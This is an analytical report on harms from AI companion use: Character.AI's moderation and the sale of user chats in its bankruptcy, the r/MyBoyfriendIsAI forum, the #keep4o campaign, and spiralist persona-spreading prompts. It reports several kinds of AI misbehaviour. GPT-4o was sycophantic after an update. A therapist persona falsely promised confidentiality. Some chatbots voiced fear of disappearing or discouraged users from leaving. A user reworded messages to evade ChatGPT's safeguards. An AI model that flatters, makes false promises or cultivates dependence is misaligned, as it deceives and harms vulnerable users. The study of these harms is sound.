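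Attention is extremely uneven across characters. The median character in the random sample had 796 message exchanges, while the median popular character had 28.8 million. At five minutes each, one moderator could read all 1,468 popular descriptions in about three working weeks, but that review would not catch the anorexia coaches. The busiest of Graphika's three examples had 15,000 chats. Even at 100 exchanges per chat, its total would be 1.5 million, far below the popular median. A moderator would have to search for those characters by subject.

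Character.AI uses a basic filter to check what creators enter for slurs, profanity and other problem words. Kieserman and colleagues nevertheless found a character whose description called it a paedophile. They reported it, but it was still on the site several months later.

### Intimate chats as a company asset

People tell chatbot characters things they might not tell a doctor or a parent. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Its users have therefore built up a very large archive of private conversations.

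Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and warned that the platform would close if nobody offered to keep it running. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025.

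The first deal for the platform was with Smirks and Pangs, a new company, for $10 million in cash. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterwards.

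The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's auction of user chats, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, about one in ten of them belonging to minors. The data also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The attorneys general said that some chats were sexual and that in others users discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. They also pointed to the company's privacy policy, which read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

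Some characters had promised users more privacy than the policy did. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay confidential. The model was generating what a therapist might say, and it could not control what the company kept or sold. A convincing persona can therefore create a privacy hazard as well as an emotional one, because it encourages people to disclose more.

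Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid, worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Under the announced terms, adults' accounts and data will move to the buyer, but those of under-18s will not. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

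Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but perhaps not in full. The states had also objected to selling chats people had while they were minors. Someone who joined at 15 and is now 19 may no longer count as an under-18 user, and a child who gave a false birth date may never have counted as one.

Character.AI replies that the buyer will run the platform and is not a data broker, and that moving the chats lets people keep their characters and histories. Many users would probably want that. The company could satisfy those users and still protect the rest by transferring only the chats of adults who agree and requiring the buyer to honour deletion requests.

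### What was listed beforehand

Developers had listed several of these harms. In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included erotic material and encouragement of self-harm among the content an early version of the model could produce. A year earlier, Google had warned in its paper on LaMDA, a chatbot Character.AI's founders had helped build, that people might use such systems to imitate particular individuals. Character.AI put a notice above its chats reminding users that characters' words were made up. This may help someone who mistakes a character for a real doctor, but not someone looking for an anorexia coach, who already knows it is a chatbot.

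The groups were at least partly known. Eating-disorder and self-harm networks had been active for years, and a developer could have found them by asking which groups would want a companion that never refuses. OpenAI's entry on self-harm named a kind of content, so it would not have led staff to these networks. The builders of sexual characters had no such history, but 4chan's contests began in 2021, the year Character.AI was founded, so a developer watching the hobby would have found them early.

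Character.AI knew well how harmful characters could reach strangers, because its product let users publish characters for others to chat with. Its word filter was a weak control. Reviewing the full text of each character before publication would be more effective, since a single check could prevent thousands of harmful chats, but it would not cover character cards that people load into other programs.

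Lawmakers had also foreseen that a failed company might sell private data. After the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000, Congress required courts to appoint a privacy ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data against its own privacy policy. Character.AI could have applied that lesson by deleting old chats unless the user asked to keep them, which would have left much less to sell.

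## People in relationships with chatbots on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that opened in December 2024, mostly describe relationships with ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant rather than a companion. The forum had more than 27,000 members when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied it in 2025, and *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 75,000 a few months later. Members comfort one another, celebrate anniversaries and trade advice on keeping a chatbot's character stable when its developer changes the model. Unlike people who make deepfakes, members mainly put themselves at risk, and it is not clear whether the forum increases or reduces that risk.

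### Sampling and sorting the posts

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from the forum's first nine months. Reddit's API provided only top-ranked posts, so the sample favours posts that members liked over those they ignored or voted down.

The researchers used a language model to convert each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar lists. An algorithm then grouped the posts with similar lists. The researchers tried between 3 and 20 groups and chose six, because adding more made the posts within each group only slightly more alike. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a title for each group, and the researchers checked its work.

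| Theme | Share of posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of couples | 19.9% | AI-generated portraits, imagined trips, anniversary gifts |
| Relationships through ChatGPT | 18.3% | Custom instructions, feedback to the chatbot, lost chats |
| Dating and romance | 17.0% | Falling in love, weddings, telling a human partner |
| Model updates and loss | 16.7% | Grief, comparisons of versions, backups |
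| Introductions | 16.5% | A companion's name and how the pair met |
| Community support | 11.6% | Relief at finding others, reassurance, replies to critics |

Claude also labeled every post on 19 other points, such as which chatbot the member used, how the relationship began and what good or harm it had done. To check the labels, the researchers gave a second model, GPT-5-nano, the same task. On average, for points that allowed several labels, the two models agreed on only about half of the labels that either gave a post. The percentages are therefore rough, and small differences between them mean little.

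### How the relationships began

About one post in six explained how the relationship started, with 10.2% of the sample describing an unplanned start and 6.5% a deliberate one. Most of the unplanned relationships grew out of practical use. One member worked with a chatbot on poetry, problem-solving and creative projects for several months before any romance began.

Nearly four in ten of the posts that said how the relationship began described a deliberate choice, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally". The unplanned share may also be inflated, because members tend to follow a script when they introduce themselves, stressing that they were not looking for love. Still, some people clearly do become attached by accident. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to find an AI partner,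 and several had started by using a chatbot for job applications or creative writing. A developer that watched only for people who ask a chatbot to be their girlfriend would have missed all of them.

### What members reported

The table gives the main benefits and harms that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found. One post can count under several headings.

| Benefit | Share of posts | Harm or worry | Share of posts |
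|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | Emotional dependence | 9.5% |
| Support at any hour | 11.9% | Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| A safe place to express feelings | 9.9% | Avoiding human relationships | 4.3% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% | Manipulation by companies | 2.3% |
| Better self-understanding | 6.0% | Damaged ties with family or friends | 2.1% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% | Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |

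Claude judged that 25.4% of the posts described a clear net benefit, 3.0% a clear net harm and 2.4% a mixture. The remaining 69% or so did not address the question.

Members' accounts vary widely. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that conversations with a chatbot were restful and left them more energy for human friends. Another had applied to work a 13-hour shift to pay for access to the model behind a lost companion. A third relied on a companion to avoid self-harm, after opening up to people who then left. This member suspected that the forum was an "echo chamber" but knew of nowhere else to talk about it.

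Some of the paper's summary figures are less reassuring than they sound. The overview refers to 71% of people who "report no negative effects", but this figure is a share of posts, and a post that contained only a couple's portrait would count towards it. The overview also describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes every post that did not mention a human partner.

All these percentages are shares of posts, not of people. Even if a different member had written each post, the sample would cover less than 6% of the membership. It also misses people who left because the relationship went badly. If 100 people start relationships with a chatbot, it might help 50 of them and harm the other 50. If 40 of those it helped keep posting but only 10 of those it harmed do, 80% of those still posting will be people it helped. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study that recruited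 from similar Reddit groups, acknowledges that such samples probably contain too many people who are already invested in these relationships.

Forum posts are better evidence of what the group does, since its members mostly interact by posting. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion forums and found that only 45% were about the writer's own relationship, even though the search terms favoured such posts.

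### What the group adds to one person's attachment

People can become strongly attached to a chatbot without belonging to any forum. It answers at any hour, rarely criticises and, if it has a memory, brings up things the user said weeks ago. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said that the chatbot had started the romance by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband". Others described chatbots that seemed reluctant to end a conversation or wrote that they were afraid of disappearing, and these behaviours often strengthened the bond.

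Members of the forum make their relationships with chatbots public, and other members congratulate them. Newcomers introduce their companions by name and describe how they met, and others welcome the pair. Some members wear wedding rings, and one described holding "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding". Weekly threads are open to everyone's pictures, however rough. This recognition may make the relationships more satisfying and also harder to give up.

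Members also teach one another how to keep a companion's character stable. While the chatbot still sounds right, a member asks it to describe its own style and saves the answer. If an update changes the chatbot, the member pastes the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which the model receives with every conversation, so that the new model can imitate the old character. Others keep diaries of important conversations, repeat set phrases that evoke the old manner, or move all their documents to another company's chatbot.

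This advice can overlap with techniques shared on jailbreaking forums. One interviewee wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's safeguards, though another rejected jailbreaks as too much like hacking a partner. In a survey of 43 people with AI companions, Lee and colleagues found that respondents tended to make more effort to steer their companions after joining a community that shares knowledge. But they ranked the online community's influence on their relationship below their own, the companion's and the company's. The survey is small, and people may underestimate how much they have learned from others, but the results suggest that the community mostly strengthens existing bonds.

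The group also provides a lot of comfort. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found members seeking validation in 28.5% of posts, offering support in 18.6%, and warning others about risks in only 1.9%. When a stranger asked one member if they were insane to want to marry a robot, the member turned the insult into a celebratory picture and shared it.

Such hostility affects people. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, began to question the relationship after reading comments that people use AI because nobody loves them. A forum's reassurance can protect members from such cruelty, but it may also lead a member to dismiss a sister who correctly points out that the member no longer goes out.

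The forum's rules restrain some behaviour. Moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because it tends to derail conversations. They also require posts outside certain threads to be at least 95% human-written, and exclude minors and personas presented as minors. The consciousness ban probably keeps some members better grounded, but it also sends people who believe their companion is conscious to other groups, where they may meet less disagreement.

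### Loneliness in experiments and over time

Experiments give better evidence about the chatbot's own effect, because researchers decide who uses one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than doing so with a randomly assigned human peer. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

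Giving up chatbots can also help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants (84.4%) mainly used AI for productivity, so the study did not test the effect of giving up a romantic companion. It suggests that even practical use can displace human contact, perhaps because people ask a chatbot things they would otherwise ask a colleague.

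These results are compatible, because a chatbot may make a lonely evening easier and still leave someone lonelier over a year if they see fewer people as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) supports this possibility. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people accounted for the link. The study adjusted for the many people who dropped out, but it did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose friendships were already fading may have been the ones who kept using it.

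The closest comparison between forum members and non-members concerns Replika, an app sold as a companion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, matched 1,984 people who posted about their Replika on Reddit with people who posted about general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. They compared the groups' language in the year before and the year after each Replika user's first post in a Replika forum. Expressions of loneliness rose by 63% to 106% relative to the three comparison groups, and expressions of suicidal thoughts by 28% to 52%. The Replika users' posts also focused more on relationships with others.

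These large percentages probably reflect a low starting point, since the extra rise in lonely posts was only about half a percentage point in a separate regression. More importantly, the "after" period began with a person's first forum post, which may have come long after they installed the app, so the comparison combines the effects of the chatbot and the forum. It may also reflect a change in where people wrote, because the "before" period contained no posts in Replika forums, where loneliness is an ordinary topic. Someone whose loneliness hadn't changed could therefore appear lonelier after they started posting there.

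### Whether the community is a harm

The main argument that these groups help is that they reduce isolation. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* kept the relationship secret and said the worst part was being unable to tell anyone. A forum gives such a person people to talk to. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another interview study, describes a woman whose only company had long been her AI partner until she became active in a community of people with similar relationships. Experienced members there also looked after newer ones. The researchers regard this contact with peers as a moderating force.

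The opposing argument is that the group helps people stay in relationships they might otherwise leave. A lone user whose chatbot changes overnight may be sad for a week and then give up, whereas a forum member gets instructions for restoring it and encouragement to try. Whether this is harmful depends largely on how a longer relationship affects that person. It prolongs the damage if the chatbot has displaced their friends, but some members report that their chatbot gives them the confidence to see friends more often, and for them a longer relationship would extend that benefit.

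For someone who already has an AI partner and hides it, joining the forum is probably better than having nobody to tell. The forum looks riskier for a member who partly wants to end the relationship, because so few posts warn of risks. Nobody has properly tested either judgement. To test them, researchers could invite a random half of a group of companion users to join a forum, then compare the two halves' loneliness and time spent with other people a year later.

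Outside attempts to end these relationships may not help much. Lee and colleagues found that restrictions on romantic talk rarely stopped their interviewees. Several moved their companions to other services, including Grok, which they liked because it had fewer restrictions. One moved to a model on their own computer, where no company could notice if the user was in crisis.

### How OpenAI's list changed

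In August 2024, four months before the forum opened, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4o System Card* that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact. It said this could benefit lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. During early testing, staff had seen people use phrases such as "This is our last day together" with the model. OpenAI also recognised that a product that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. It promised further study, but the passage on emotional reliance describes no test or safeguard for the problem.

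In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o too flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that May, explains how this happened. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and those ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

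That account also shows why listing emotional reliance had made little difference. OpenAI was researching the subject but had not yet made it part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people who fall in love with a chatbot. OpenAI added that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus", although use of ChatGPT for such advice had grown considerably over the previous year.

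After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that the new model was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but it had no standard test for this until October. On that test, the August version of ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable answers 50.7% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An updated version scored 97.6%. The test concentrated on situations that existing models handled badly, so the 50.7% score does not mean that the August model failed half the time in ordinary use.

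OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, 14 months after the GPT-4o system card. It also gave the first estimates of how common heightened attachment is, with possible signs in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change considerably.

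The rates depend on OpenAI's definition of concerning attachment, which requires signs of an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of the person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A member with a job, close friends and an AI boyfriend might not meet it. This is the same semantic uncertainty as in the earlier example of dependence, and experts have not resolved it. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time.

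In October 2025, OpenAI announced that verified adults would be able to have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. It abandoned that plan in March 2026, partly because of concerns about attachment and social isolation, according to Lee and colleagues.

### What was listed beforehand

OpenAI listed this kind of harm in the GPT-4o system card before the forum existed, but three months after it made the model available in ChatGPT in May 2024. The hazard was already known by then, since researchers had been studying people's attachment to Replika for years.

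OpenAI listed lonely individuals as people who might benefit, but did not mention that users might gather to support one another's relationships with chatbots. r/replika, where more than 10,000 people posted between January 2023 and February 2025, was a clear precedent. OpenAI could easily have expected a similar community to form around a chatbot with far more users.

OpenAI's system card covered features that could draw in an individual user, such as a humanlike voice and a memory for details, but not what users would teach one another, including how to rebuild a companion after an update. Covering this would have suggested a practical test of how the model responds with the custom instructions that members share. A chatbot that normally encourages people to see their friends may stop doing so when instructed to act as a devoted husband.

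## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, it restored the model within days after users protested. In February 2026, it kept the model withdrawn despite protests, and some users were still campaigning eight months later. One of the main safety advantages of hosting a model is that the company can withdraw it if it is harmful. But the people most attached to the model may suffer when they lose it, and by acting together they can make a company reluctant to remove it.

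### Replika and Soulmate

Two companion apps had already shown how users might react. In 2023, the developer of one of them, Replika, removed its erotic role-play features. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a study by Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users equated the change with their companion's death. They expressed grief and betrayal, and began to argue about what the company owed them. The companions could still chat, so these users were mourning a change in behaviour. A safety update might therefore cause distress similar to that caused by closing a service.

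Soulmate, another companion app, shut down altogether. Jaime Banks, whose study Lai also describes, found that users spoke of the shutdown as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt that it belonged to that one app grieved for it as dead.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Users filled the r/ChatGPT forum with complaints. By 10 August, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back, but only paying subscribers regained access. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

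In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. In an October livestream, Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it for the time being, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima.

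On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. The company explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use. OpenAI plans to retire the last text versions from the API on 14 January 2027.

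OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many people use ChatGPT each day, so the number choosing GPT-4o has to be estimated. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer, and 0.1% of that is 700,000, but fewer people use it on any one day. If half of the weekly users used it each day, about 350,000 people were choosing GPT-4o daily, which fits the Journal's estimate of "hundreds of thousands".

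Campaigners fairly objected that most of the users OpenAI counted could not have chosen GPT-4o, because they did not pay. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Subscribers also had to pick the model from a submenu for every new chat, so some who preferred it may not have bothered. Even so, probably only a minority of subscribers chose it.

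### What Lai found in the first protests

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. More than half the accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. The sample therefore represents an active core of protesters better than it represents everyone who missed the model.

Two people read every post and labelled its themes. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, including one by someone who had used it as a partner in a creative business. About 27% expressed attachment, and 6% expressed both. These shares depend on how the readers defined each theme. They also marked 33% of posts as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool, so a looser definition of attachment would have given a higher figure.

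Many attached users tied their companion to this model. One, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests this is why few posts discussed moving to another company's chatbot. For someone who believes the companion exists only in GPT-4o, pressuring OpenAI is the only way to get it back.

Lai also tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice were more likely to frame their protest in terms of rights. A program searched each post for set phrases and scored it from 0 to 3 for loss of choice. It separately searched for language about rights, such as "consent" or "user control", and about grief and attachment.

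| Score | Typical wording | Posts | Rights language | Grief or attachment language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | None, or "without warning" | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | "No option", "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | "Forced", "dictated" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that scored at least 1 for loss of choice and 14.9% of posts that scored 0, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that scored 2 or 3, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Loss of choice had no clear link with grief or attachment language, for which the ratio at the same threshold was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96).

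The higher ratio comes entirely from the 31 posts with the strongest wording. About 16 of them used rights language, compared with the four or five expected at the rate of the other posts. Lai therefore treats the jump at a score of 3 as suggestive. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because a few accounts wrote so many of the posts.

None of this shows that losing a choice caused people to demand rights. Everyone in the sample was reacting to the same removal, so there was no comparison group that had kept the choice. Someone who already saw technology companies as bullies might use both "forced" and "rights". The two lists of phrases may also overlap, since Lai's examples include "removed without consent" in one and "consent" in the other. The program found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers had judged to be about loss of choice.

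Lai calls the result only an association, but the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) presented the study as proof that coercion had made the protest mathematically predictable. It also turned a ratio between posts into a claim about people, stating that a user denied a choice is twice as likely to join the resistance.

The campaigners (#Keep4o Community, 2026) later did their own, much larger count, using a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts with a clear theme, 44% were about the company's power and its decisions to retire models. But the most common reason people gave for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship with it. The count supports Lai's broad picture of people who are both attached to a model and angry about how a company treats them, though the campaigners had an interest in the result.

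### The movement through 2026

The largest petition opened in April 2025, four months before the first removal, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. That figure comes from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A petition from early February 2026 asked OpenAI to release the model's weights for non-commercial research, but received only 472 signatures.

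Three days before the retirement, the #keep4o movement threatened mass subscription cancellations unless OpenAI restored the model, released text-only weights and apologised. Some users posted screenshots of their cancellations, but these do not show how many subscribers left. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, with placards and hundreds of paper cranes.

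Others mourned in private or on video. Sixth Tone, a magazine about China, described a woman who held a funeral for her digital husband on the day GPT-4o was retired. She had wanted to cancel her subscription, but she subscribed to the new model after reading GPT-4o's request that she think of it as their child. Campaigners allege that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to describe the transition as positive, but her account does not show whether such an instruction led to this request.

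The campaigners also called on the US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers, and prepared a survey of users for the justice departments of California and Delaware. Supporters of another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, urged people to file disability-law complaints with the US Justice Department. A post on Google's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, cites a #Keep4o submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and makes a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

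量子位 observes that the campaigners' demands shrank over time. At first they wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. In May 2026, they proposed that users pay extra for an unchanging copy with a daily usage limit. In July, an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not replied to the campaign by October.

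The alliance argued that publishing GPT-4o's weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for hacking, biological threats and autonomous behaviour in 2024. Those ratings do not cover the model's effect on people who depend on it, which is the risk at issue here. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o discussed that risk separately. Once the weights were published, OpenAI also could not withdraw the model. A promise to preserve the weights privately would avoid this problem, but it would not restore users' access to their companions.

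Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o's character on models they could run themselves. *Open Source GPT-4o* planned two guides, one for beginners using a small model and one based on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. Such copies can imitate GPT-4o's style, but The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* cites an OpenAI developer who explained that random factors in training change a model's personality each time it is trained. If so, even OpenAI could not retrain the same character, which helps explain why campaigners want the original weights.

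### Benefits to users and reasons for retirement

Some users say GPT-4o helped them in important ways, and if they are right, losing it would be a serious loss. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. In the campaigners' survey of 645 people, 75% said their connections with other people had improved while they had stable access to the model. Many respondents with disabilities used it as an aid, for example to organise their thoughts.

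The survey is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o worked. Its organisers belonged to the campaign, and respondents chose to take part and had to recall how they had felt earlier. The campaigners compare the reported improvement to the effect of antidepressants, but antidepressant trials have control groups and this survey had none. The survey is better evidence that hundreds of people believed they needed the model, and that many had tried alternatives without success.

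The users' complaint about notice is stronger. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, but users got 15 days. Platformer's columnist had argued in August that people should have at least several months to switch models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI now sets a minimum of six months' notice for API customers before it retires a generally available model, though it may shorten this for safety or compliance reasons. The last text versions of GPT-4o in the API are getting three months.

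OpenAI also had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. The model's best-known fault was the flattering update of April 2025, and according to the Journal it remained too flattering after OpenAI rolled that update back. By early February 2026, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. One recent suit alleged that GPT-4o had coached a man towards suicide.

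Allegations in lawsuits are unproven, and case counts can also mislead. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of which involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of this period, so it would probably account for many cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. Stronger evidence comes from inside OpenAI. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

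OpenAI's public announcement mentioned usage and improvements to newer models, but not this difficulty. The omission made the retirement look like a commercial decision, and users could reasonably ask why a company would take away something they paid for and valued. If OpenAI had published its safety evidence, outsiders could have judged whether 15 days was justified, though some would still have disagreed.

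### Why withdrawal becomes harder

Rolling back or withdrawing a model is a standard way to limit harm after release. OpenAI rolled back the flattering update of April 2025 within days. Few people had time to become attached to that version, and many were mocking it. But withdrawing a model that people have talked to every day for a year can also cause harm.

Suppose 400,000 people are attached to a model, and one in 100,000 of them will come to serious harm if it is withdrawn suddenly. Sudden withdrawal then harms four people. Suppose 12 weeks' notice would reduce this to one. If the model seriously harms two people a week while it remains available, giving notice leads to 24 + 1 = 25 cases, so the developer should withdraw it at once. If it harms one person every ten weeks, giving notice leads to 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 cases, which is better than four. The two options lead to the same number of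 cases if the model harms one person every four weeks.

A developer has to choose without knowing either rate well. Nobody has measured how many people were seriously harmed by GPT-4o's retirement, though one user, a former family therapist, warned the Journal that it could lead to suicides. Such warnings deserve attention when a company plans support for its users, but they cannot by themselves justify keeping a model available, because the model may do equally serious harm and the people it harms may have no campaign to speak for them.

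An organised community can make a model harder to withdraw in ways that separate users could not. Its members can agree on a date for cancelling subscriptions, fill a livestream with questions and keep a story in the news for months. In August 2025, this pressure got GPT-4o back, which showed users that protest could work. Paying users kept the model for another six months. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* uses the word "whiplash" to describe OpenAI's quick reversal after it had introduced a more muted model.

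Communities can also improve these decisions. The campaigners gathered more than 1,300 accounts of what GPT-4o had done for people, and by objecting to rerouting, they told OpenAI how a safety measure felt to the users it affected. A developer could use such material to find out what a replacement model lacks.

An OpenAI researcher treated the movement itself as evidence against GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, the researcher argued that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. This may be true of some users, but the argument leaves them no way to object, because any protest would count as further proof. People also mourn other models. About 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models on 2 August 2025, five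 days before GPT-5 came out.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude 3 Opus available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI could preserve GPT-4o's weights at little risk, but keeping the model available would be harder to justify because OpenAI's own officials had struggled to contain its harms.

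Developers can also tell users at launch how long they expect to offer a model and which safety problems would make them withdraw it sooner. This would not prevent attachment, but people could consider it before building a business or a relationship around the model. OpenAI has continued to give short notice for some ChatGPT features. On 10 November 2026, it announced that two older voice modes would close on 11 December, and users started a petition to save one of them, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

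### What was listed beforehand

Researchers and journalists had described this harm before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Replika's users had grieved over a changed companion in 2023, and Ciriello and colleagues had published their study in January 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI itself warned about emotional reliance, which makes a model's withdrawal painful. But Altman seemed surprised a year later, which suggests that the company had not planned for the effects of withdrawing the model.

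The group was partly foreseeable when GPT-4o was released, because Replika's users had shown that people would protest together over an AI companion. By August 2025 there were more specific signs, including a petition to keep GPT-4o that had been open since April. OpenAI expected resistance to the second withdrawal, and staff discussed how to announce it respectfully.

OpenAI does not seem to have anticipated in 2025 that users would turn private losses into a public campaign and persuade the company to restore a model it had just replaced. A hazard list that included this risk would have covered a model's retirement as well as its release. It would have shown the need for a longer notice period for ordinary retirements and a published rule for emergencies, both of which OpenAI could have prepared before anyone had become attached to GPT-4o.

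## Groups that spread chatbot personas, known as spiralism

Spiralism is a loose set of mystical beliefs about conscious AI that grew out of long conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, in the spring of 2025. Users posted the resulting texts online, including prompts meant to make other people's chatbots take on a similar persona, and set up forums and Discord groups around them. Unlike the campaigners in the last section, who wanted one particular model back, spiralists often move their personas from one company's model to another, so withdrawing a model does not end the practice. The name comes from Adele Lopez, a software engineer who wrote the most detailed account of these groups.

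### Lopez's account, month by month

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, along with a few other websites. She set out to study what people call AI psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality while using a chatbot, but concluded that she had found something broader. She saw almost no examples from before January 2025, a small number over the next few months and a sudden increase at the start of April.

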